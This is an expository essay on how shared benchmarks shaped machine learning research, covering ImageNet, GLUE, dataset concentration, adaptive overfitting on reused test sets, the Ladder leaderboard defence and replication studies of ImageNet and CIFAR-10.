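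Microsoft's Switchboard system shows a larger gain of the same kind. Its individual recognisers had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7%. The team combined them using an automatic search that added whichever component helped most at each step, and set the weights on development data. The combination's error rate was 5.8%. On CallHome, the best single recogniser had an error rate of 12.2%, and the combination had 11.0%.

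Small gains can also be due to chance. On a test the size of Switchboard, 0.1 percentage points is 21 words. If a change alters the result on 200 words, making some right and others wrong, chance alone will often produce a net difference of 14 words or more in either direction. A gain of 21 words is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, and a team that keeps every change of this size will keep some useless ones. This need not do much harm as long as the useful changes outnumber the harmful ones, but the loop does need a large test set. A team that checks the same data every hour may also end up tuning its system to the quirks of that data, so the referee's separate data remained important.

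### Working rules

Researchers who work this way follow a few rules of thumb, and each rule depends on some of the conditions that made the 1992 digit test work.

Researchers start with a strong baseline, meaning the best simple or existing method, which a new one has to beat. *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, by Juels and Wattenberg, shows why the baseline needs to be strong. Genetic algorithms search for solutions by breeding a population of candidates, and other researchers had published elaborate ones for two problems, one of them in scheduling. Juels and Wattenberg instead made one random change at a time and kept it if the result was no worse. This simpler method did as well as the genetic algorithms or better. A baseline is only useful if everyone works on the same task and the answers stay fixed, because otherwise old and new scores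 are hard to compare.

Researchers change one thing at a time. If they make two changes together and the score does not move, one may have helped and the other hurt. Testing changes separately takes more runs, so scoring has to take little time and effort. The system must also behave the same way whenever somebody tests it, or the difference between two scores might come from the testing rather than the change. Even when these conditions hold, a researcher who tests changes separately will discard those that only work in combination.

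When a system is finished, researchers remove one component at a time and score what is left. These tests, called ablations, show which components contribute to its performance. For a system with ten optional components, removing each in turn takes ten extra runs, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Ablation therefore also depends on scoring that takes little time and effort, and on failures doing no serious harm, since researchers are deliberately building systems that will probably be worse.

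Finally, they keep the feedback cycle short. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that an environment in which an AI system can practise has to be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable", meaning that the system can start again, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. This again requires scoring that takes little effort and failures that do no lasting damage, since an attempt that does lasting damage cannot be reset.

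None of these rules requires the test cases to represent the ones that matter, so a team can follow them all and still see its score rise every week on the wrong data.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 blog post, turns this experience into a general prediction. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. For others it is the reverse: anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

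- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many solutions can be checked at once.
- **Low noise:** the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Most benchmarks lack the last property because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many questions still produces a graded score.

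Wei has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts receive. The loop is the same as the speech researchers', except that a computer makes the changes and can make far more of them. Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or tests for code. Annotation is work of this kind. Such preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers is useful for checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but it will not include every correct one. Similarly, BLEU's handful of human translations will not include every correct translation.

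As evidence, Wei says that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the argument. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, the record of solved benchmarks cannot show how much slower progress on those tasks would have been. "Proportional" is also too precise, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. Wei's list is still a good account of what the loop needs.

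I would be wary, too, of treating "low noise" as a single property.

Random mistakes in an answer key make a ranking less reliable, but they tend to average out over many items, as Dorner and Hardt's result shows. More data does not fix a scoring method that consistently rewards the wrong thing, as BLEU sometimes did, and a faster loop leads researchers to optimize for the wrong target sooner.

### Numbers and insight

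Church, who admired Wayne's programme, complained in another 2017 column that papers offered less and less insight even as their numbers improved. He recalls a speaker from an industrial laboratory who in effect refused to reveal how he had achieved his results. With neural networks, Church writes, authors were now saying that they did not know how they had achieved theirs. Busy reviewers made this worse by turning straight to the results table to look for the number in bold.

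Church gives an example of what such reviewing can miss. SIGIR, the main conference on text retrieval, rejected the paper on PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine. When Church later criticised the decision, prominent members of that community defended it by saying that the paper's evaluation was inadequate. The paper later received about 10,000 citations. Church calls leaderboards a useful service and does not want to abolish them, but he thinks authors should treat a good score as a starting point and go on to explain why their method works.

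In *Position*, a paper arguing that ideas should be at the centre of machine learning research, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers start with an idea about how a system works, derive a visible pattern that the idea predicts, and design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two data points and their labels. If mixup works by making the model behave more smoothly between data points, then the model's outputs should change roughly in a straight line as one input is gradually blended into another. Researchers can check this whether or not mixup tops a leaderboard, and often without much computing power.

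Ablations partly address the complaint because they show which component produced a gain, but they don't show why. Diaz-Rodriguez also objects that researchers often run them without a hypothesis, so later work can't build on the results.

He also gives two arguments against his own proposal: shared benchmarks help a large field coordinate, and they are harder to manipulate than an experiment a researcher designs to test a favourite idea. He replies that negative controls, cases where the idea predicts no effect, can make a tailored experiment just as rigorous. Controls certainly help, but the researcher still chooses them, while competitors in a common task don't choose the test.

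There is also a historical reply, part of which comes from Church himself. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) report that colleagues suggested the field was slow to accept deep neural networks because it had no way to tell whether they were a good idea. Shared benchmarks provided a way to tell, which Church and Liberman think was good for neural networks. The suggestion comes from private conversations, so it is not strong evidence. But a field that insisted on explanations first would have had to reject these networks, because theory lagged well behind their performance. Church and Liberman reproduce a list by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun of other inventions that came before their theories. It dates the steam engine to between 1595 and 1715, and thermodynamics to 1824.

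## How shared targets and leaderboards organised vision and language research

Researchers who share a test can agree that one method beats another while still disagreeing about how speech, vision or language works. BBN's entry in the first DARPA speech tests was a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that finds the words most likely to have produced a recording. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". In 1987 BBN's system scored slightly higher than CMU's rule-based system, but the two were given different tests. Stronger evidence came in 1988, when five more teams took part and the statistical approach won decisively.

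Scores are also easier to use than papers. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, the sociologist Bernard Koch guesses that perhaps five graduate students can read a given paper, go through its code and judge it in detail. Everyone else, including most funders, can at least read the score. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that shared datasets also let newcomers in, because a well-funded institution has already paid to collect and label the data. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to get into the main machine learning venues, though it was never enough by itself.

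### Rival schools with no common test

Before the mid-1980s, AI research had no such test for most of its claims. Koch and Peterson trace its rival schools to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, at Carnegie Mellon, wrote programs that imitated the shortcuts people use to solve problems. John McCarthy, at Stanford, thought that reasoning should follow formal logic. Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. All four built programs that manipulate symbols, an approach called symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, worked instead on neural networks, in which many simple connected units learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

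These schools could not settle their differences, partly because they wanted different things from a theory. Some wanted it to resemble the mind or the brain, and others cared more about mathematical rigour. McCarthy complained that they had "separate empires". Researchers demonstrated their methods on toy problems, such as a virtual world of blocks, and success there rarely carried over to anything larger. Sponsors had little other evidence to judge the work by. According to a history commissioned by DARPA, programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess it, so they watched how confident a speaker seemed and how other grant-holders reacted.

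One dispute did end in a proof, in 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that Rosenblatt's perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, could not solve a certain class of easy problems. The proof was correct but covered only one design, yet it caused interest in neural networks as a whole to collapse. Interest recovered only in the 1980s, when researchers showed that networks with extra layers do not have this limitation.

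Koch and Peterson draw the contrast between the two periods a little too sharply. The speech programme of the 1970s had numerical targets, though it had no common recordings. And a shared test might not have helped the symbolic schools much, because their computers could handle only toy problems such as stacking virtual blocks, and a leaderboard would have measured only performance on those problems.

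### How ImageNet was built

PASCAL VOC, a yearly computer vision contest that began in 2005, required systems to recognise 20 kinds of object. By 2010 it had about 20,000 images. The ImageNet challenge, which began that year, had 1,000 categories and almost 1.5 million images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers put the challenge together.

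The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of English synonyms in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog. To find pictures for a category, the team typed its synonyms into several image search engines. Each search returned at most about a thousand images, so they added words from the category above ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

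Many of the results were wrong, and a small team could not check millions of pictures. The organisers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers judged each image independently. The number who had to agree depended on the category, because more people can recognise a cat than a Burmese cat. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a first sample of images, and the organisers used these votes to estimate how much agreement they needed for the rest. They later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five mistakes, an error rate of about 0.3%.

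The full ImageNet collection grew to 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The challenge used a fixed subset with about 1.2 million training images. The organisers collected new images for the test, 150,000 in the first year and 100,000 after that. From 2011, they never released the test labels. Entrants ran their own systems on the test images and sent their answers to a server, much as NIST's entrants had done in 1992.

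Each photograph had only one official label, although a picture of a dog on a sofa contains at least two objects. The main metric made allowance for this by giving each system five guesses. As *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines it,

top-5 error = (images whose label is not among the five guesses) / (all images).

Five random guesses out of 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.5% of the time. The metric is also lenient when categories are similar. From 2012 the categories included 120 breeds of dog, and a system that could narrow a spaniel down to five similar breeds got full credit even if it could not distinguish between them.

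### The 2012 result

In 2012 most of the leading teams used roughly the same method. They computed descriptions of small patches of each image with hand-designed formulas, combined these into one long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, entering as SuperVision, instead trained a convolutional neural network on the raw pixels. This kind of network detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image and learns from the examples which patterns are useful. Theirs had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and took about a week to train on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games.

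The official ImageNet (2012) results include two SuperVision entries. The one trained only on the supplied images had a top-5 error of 16.4%, and the other, which used extra ImageNet images, had 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The margin was 9.8 points on equal data and 10.9 points for the better entry, and only the second fits Koch and Peterson's statement that the network won by over 10%. Even the smaller margin amounts to 9,750 of the 100,000 test images, and chance would typically shift the gap by less than 0.2 points.

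The next three teams, from Tokyo, Oxford and a collaboration between Xerox and the French institute INRIA, had been refining similar methods and finished within 0.9 points of one another. SuperVision also won the contest for locating an object as well as naming it, with 34.2% error on the supplied data against Oxford's 50.0%. ImageNet's own analysis found that SuperVision beat the runner-up in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few kinds of picture.

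The network soon became known as AlexNet. The later winners were neural networks too, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives their error rates:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The first two results in this table come from slightly different tests, because the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the error rates of 16.4% and 6.7% are directly comparable. The textbook puts the error rate of a trained human at about 5%, which ResNet was the first to beat. If the estimated 0.3% rate of labelling mistakes is right, those mistakes could have accounted for up to a seventh of the winner's errors by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification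 contest.

### Why it changed minds

Neural networks had gone out of fashion again by the early 2000s, and the objections to them were reasonable. Training was slow, took a lot of tuning and several attempts, and was not guaranteed to find the best solution. Support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible gap, had better mathematical guarantees and did at least as well on the datasets of the time.

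The ImageNet result did not answer the theoretical objections, but sceptics could not accuse the Toronto team of choosing a convenient dataset or a weak rival. Other people had chosen the images, competitors had tuned their own systems, and the organisers had done the scoring. AlexNet also introduced no new theory to dispute. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but far larger.

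The field moved quickly to neural networks. Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018, and found that work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013 while work on the main alternatives stayed flat. Facebook hired LeCun that year to start a research laboratory, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. By then, teams working on a different problem, finding every object in a cluttered scene, were also building on the classification contest. ImageNet's 2014 results show that the leading entry on this task, from the GoogLeNet team, started from a network already trained on the classification images.

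The ImageNet contest was not solely responsible for this progress. Koch and Peterson note that neural networks were making similar gains on other vision datasets and in language. ImageNet also supplied the training images that such a large network needed, so the benchmark helped produce the result as well as measure it. Faster chips are a rival explanation for much of the progress.

Shared tests had also helped push neural networks aside in the first place. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers moved to support vector machines partly because these looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, a move they call "locally rational but ultimately misleading". The benchmarks correctly measured which method worked better with the data and computers of 2000, but those results did not predict which would work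 better with those of 2012.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers found it harder to settle on one target, because no single task represents all of language understanding. In 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which averaged results on nine English tasks into one score. One task was to decide whether a film review was favourable, another whether two questions meant the same thing, and several whether one sentence followed from another. Some tasks had at most a few thousand training examples, which favoured systems that had already learned something about English from other data.

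The best baseline from GLUE's organisers scored about 70. In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a neural network that had first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text and then trained briefly on each task. It scored about 80. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated human performance at 87.1 by giving the tasks to crowd workers after a short round of practice. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the top system scored 88.4.

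This result left GLUE with little room to show further progress. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The result did not show that the system understood English better than people do, because the human score came from non-experts with a few minutes' instruction and measured how often they agreed with labels that other annotators had chosen.

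Wang and colleagues had expected this and announced a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They chose its eight tasks to be easy for people but hard for BERT. Humans scored 89.8, about 18 points above the best baseline built on BERT. Two systems, from Microsoft and Google, passed the human score in January 2021. ImageNet's classification contest had lasted eight years, but systems passed the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE in less than two years each. Language researchers could no longer count on a benchmark staying useful for the length of a doctorate.

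### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated research was on particular datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that recorded which papers used which datasets for which tasks. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers in 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition or machine translation, and follows the trend from 2015 to 2020.

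Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a community has four datasets, with 70 uses of the first and 10 of each of the others. The numerator is 360 and the denominator is 800, so the coefficient is 0.45 before the correction and 0.60 after it.

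That was also the median across communities in 2020. After allowing for each community's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years. The rise was smaller in language research, where they found no rise under some versions of their statistical model.

Researchers also often used datasets created for other tasks. In the typical community, about 58% of papers did so. The figure was 72% in computer vision and 27% in language. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their systems on datasets made for that task. Most communities had created plenty of their own datasets, but researchers used them less. In the interview, Koch suggests that a paper needs a widely recognised dataset to look legitimate, even if a better one exists.

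Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace. *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023) reports that eight datasets made up 72.3% of usage in face recognition research. The creators of two of them withdrew their data because it contained people's faces without their consent, but researchers kept using both.

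However, the coefficient can rise even when communities are using more datasets, so a rise does not by itself show that they are using "fewer and fewer", as Koch says in the AIhub interview. If four new datasets with a single use each are added to the four above, the coefficient goes up from 0.60 to 0.77, although the number of datasets in use has doubled and the favourite's share has dropped from 70% to 67%. Communities kept creating datasets that few people adopted, which may explain some of the observed rise.

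Koch and colleagues did not test whether concentration distorts research or harms anyone. They regard some concentration as "necessary and healthy", because people have to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful.

### The monoculture critique

Koch and Peterson think the narrowing went well beyond datasets. They call AI research a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can produce very large harvests but reduces variety.

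Koch and Peterson argue that when researchers' careers depend on papers with record scores, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. After 2012 that system was nearly always a neural network. Neural networks improved reliably with more data and computing power, so researchers kept adding both, and influence shifted towards the companies that had the most data and computing power. In 2022, by Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs could not be scheduled.

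Meanwhile, strengths other than accuracy became harder to see. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy against the number of examples it has seen. Readers could see from these curves if a method learned from very few examples, even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Tables that report only accuracy largely replaced the curves, and readers can't see this strength in them.

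*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and neural networks. Benchmarks favour accuracy, and large networks are unusually accurate. They are also hard to understand, which makes it difficult to judge them by anything except a benchmark. On this account, as the field relies more on neural networks, it has fewer other ways to evaluate them.

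Lotfi and colleagues also argue that a research idea can arrive too early and prove useful later, but only if someone keeps working on it while it performs worse than its rivals. They compare this to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. A new approach may look bad even when it has more potential, because it has to compete with established systems that have benefited from years of tuning. Researchers published a neural approach to machine translation in 1997, for example, but statistical methods dominated for many years before neural ones could beat them.

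### What can be said in reply

Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks and still thinks they worked. He argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have done their job, since the field has advanced mainly by competing on them. Koch and Peterson concede much of this, writing that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field gave up control of its agenda, and largely because it did.

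This history also contains the strongest evidence against simply wanting more variety in research. Symbolic AI had plenty of variety, generous funding and almost complete freedom, yet for three decades its schools could not show one another who was right. Agreeing on narrow targets made progress visible. If every vision group had tested its system on its own photographs, nobody could have tracked the fall in error rates, and the Toronto result would have been one more impressive demonstration. An open contest can even help an unfashionable idea, because its supporters need only a good score, not anyone's approval.

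Lotfi and colleagues reply that a contest can only select from ideas that already exist. Neural networks were available to win in 2012 because a few researchers had kept working on them through years when other methods did better on the benchmarks. This is a good answer, and it limits how much credit benchmarks deserve, but it doesn't show how much harm they did. All the examples are of ideas that won in the end, and nobody can count the ones that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues admit this, and compare their case to protecting species without knowing which will prove important. The publication counts don't show the harm either, since research on other methods would also have stalled if neural networks were simply better.

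The practical disagreement is smaller than the word "monoculture" suggests. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, and a field could adopt their proposals and still run an ImageNet challenge every year. They propose that conferences score papers in several ways and accept the best under each, so that a highly original paper could get in without a record score. They also propose that funders support some work for longer before expecting results.

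They are more worried about alignment, where they think the reply is much weaker. Decades of use gave researchers reason to believe that a better benchmark score meant a more capable system, but nobody has comparable reason to believe that a better score on an alignment test means a better-aligned one. The reply also depends on everyone using the same tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI companies now choose to highlight serve their market positioning more than scientific comparison.

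Even for ImageNet, the reply depends on whether the falling error rates reflected real improvement. Thousands of researchers adjusted their systems to the same photographs for years, and some of the gains could have come from fitting the quirks of those photographs. Hardt reports that models largely kept their ranking on other data, although their accuracies did not hold up.

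## Why test sets kept working after thousands of reuses

Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away and using it only once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of things, such as frogs and trucks, and the researchers ran many more tests than they reported. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual rules they should have failed.

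The danger is adaptive overfitting, in which scores rise because earlier results on the same test set guided later choices, without any real improvement.

### How far a score can drift

Suppose a laboratory picks k models before anyone has looked at the test set, which has n items. Each model's measured accuracy will differ a little from its true accuracy by luck. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a difference larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large:

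P(some model is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth. With 10,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.5 points for 10,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Because of the logarithm, testing more models costs very little.

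This argument no longer works if researchers look at the scores before choosing their next model. A score on n items can take n + 1 different values, and a researcher might respond to each one differently. By the kth model there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models that the researcher could have ended up testing. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain that the bound then has to cover all of these, including the ones the researcher never tried. Putting that number into the formula in place of k gives a margin that grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, like

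√(k/n).

With 10,000 models and 10,000 items, this equals 1, or 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a test set can still give a good estimate after researchers have adapted to it. The theory then guarantees a good estimate only if the test set is much larger.

### A high score from random answers

A simple attack on a test of yes-or-no questions shows that the danger is real. Suppose the test has 10,000 questions and a server returns the accuracy of any list of answers. The attacker never reads the questions.

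1. Submit 400 lists of random answers. Each should score about 50%, but luck typically moves the score by half a point in either direction.
2. Flip every answer in the lists that scored below half, so that a list with 49.6% right becomes one with 50.4% right. The lists now average about 50.4%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the 400 lists.

The final list scores about 56%. On a typical question, the right answer has an expected lead of about three votes out of 400. Chance usually moves the margin by about 20 votes, so the majority is often wrong, but it is right more than half the time. With 10,000 submissions instead of 400, the score would be about 79%. On new questions the same method would score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

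Blum and Hardt describe a slightly weaker version of the attack, which discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. They simulated it on 12,000 labels, with 4,000 of them setting the public score, as on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The attacker's public score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this didn't prevent the attack, which works as long as the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with n = 4,000 public labels.

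### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also propose a defence called the Ladder algorithm. The server stores the lowest error rate so far and compares each new submission's error rate with it.

- If the new error rate is lower by more than a set margin η, the server reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and stores it as the new best.
- If not, the server repeats the old best.

Almost all of the attacker's random lists now get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones were slightly lucky. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the server can announce only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions it receives. This greatly reduces the number of different models that a competitor's reactions could lead to. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

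(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n) does. In return, competitors learn nothing about a submission except that it failed to beat the best by enough.

The guarantee is still too loose to explain why researchers could rely on gains of one or two points. With 10,000 items, 10,000 submissions and the most favourable η, Blum and Hardt's theorem puts the best score within about 17 points of the truth, with 95% probability.

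For real competitions, Blum and Hardt designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, based on how much the difference between two submissions varies from item to item. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. The resulting leaderboard was nearly the same as Kaggle's, apart from a few swaps among the top ten that were too small to be statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

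The Ladder is easier to defeat if one competitor opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) proposes an improved algorithm and a new attack that does more damage to earlier algorithms than to the new one.

### Testing old models on new data

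To find out whether the problems possible in theory had actually occurred, researchers had to test existing models on data that nobody had tuned them to. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection the originals came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the old ones, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check them under the original instructions. They compared the results with scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, because the models in most papers had been developed and tested on those rather than on the contest's hidden test set.

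Nearly all the models did much worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results, counting only each model's first guess:

| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
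| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop: the models had adapted to the old test images, the new images differed in kind from the old ones, or the new sample happened to be unlucky. Luck accounts for only about one point with 10,000 images. To separate the other two, they compared models of different ages. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if overfitting were to blame, they should have lost the most. In fact the more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, tended to lose less. The lines that best fit the results, in percentages, are

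CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

On ImageNet, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% on the original test images went with a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones.

Most of the drop seems to come from how people chose the images. At least ten workers looked at each candidate photograph, and Recht and colleagues recorded the share who said it showed the object. They built three test sets from the same pool and removed incorrect images by hand. On the main set, which matched the old images on this share, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. It was 3.2 points lower on a set where at least 70% of workers had selected each image, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most often selected images. The choice among correctly labelled photographs thus moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full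 range among the networks that came after AlexNet.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt offer a reason this choice matters so much. People who pick images by looking at them tend to keep simple, stereotypical views of an object. Picking images by their captions avoids some of this bias, and models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on a version of the dataset that Shirali and Hardt rebuilt this way.

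Recht and colleagues also sketch how harder images could lower every score without changing the order. They suppose that each image has a difficulty and each model a skill, and that a model is more likely to classify an image correctly the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. Under assumptions like these, slightly harder images might lower one model's accuracy from 84% to 76% and another's from 69% to 58%. The first model would still rank higher, and its lead would grow from 15 points to 18.

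This makes the slopes slightly weaker evidence, because if harder images widen the gaps between models anyway, a slope above one could hide a little overfitting among the later models. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle provides a cleaner test. In most competitions, it splits the test items at random into a public part, which sets the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, a gap between the two scores points to overfitting or luck rather than a change in the kind of data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

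Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. The largest of the competitions scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost the same. In most of the 34 competitions scored this way, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one of these had not been split properly at random, and the other four had very little data. One of the four used recordings from only seven people, and another had 90 public test items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

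The submissions with the best public scores showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank. When many competitors have nearly equal scores, small chance changes in those scores can reorder them.

On Kaggle the scores themselves largely carried over, unlike on the rebuilt ImageNet. This supports the view that ImageNet's scores fell because the photographs had changed, not because researchers had reused the old ones. But the comparison isn't perfect. Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit, and they know that private data will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to chase the public score too hard. Researchers publishing ImageNet results had no such reason.

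### A deliberately different ImageNet

These tests show whether a model does well on new data of roughly the same kind. Researchers also need to know whether they have picked the right methods. That depends on external validity, the degree to which a result on one benchmark holds on other data or in real use. For example, a method might be the best at classifying ImageNet's many dog breeds but mediocre on everything else.

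Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this by building a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. It has 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, none of which appear in ImageNet. A program chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the categories. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell their images apart was right 97% of the time.

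Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s, and trained each one from scratch on the new images. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they could have kept adjusting the training until the new ranking matched. To prevent this, they fixed the range of settings in advance and gave every design the same tuning budget.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower on ImageNot (about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85%), but their relative improvements over AlexNet were almost the same. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the correlation between the relative improvements on the two datasets was 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a field competing on ImageNot could have made much the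 same discoveries.

That may be slightly overstated. The nine designs are famous because they were big advances, so most of the gaps between them are large. The result is weaker evidence about the many small improvements published in between. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained ImageNet designs on existing datasets. Designs that did better on ImageNet tended to do better there too, but the order was not fully preserved on some small, older datasets.

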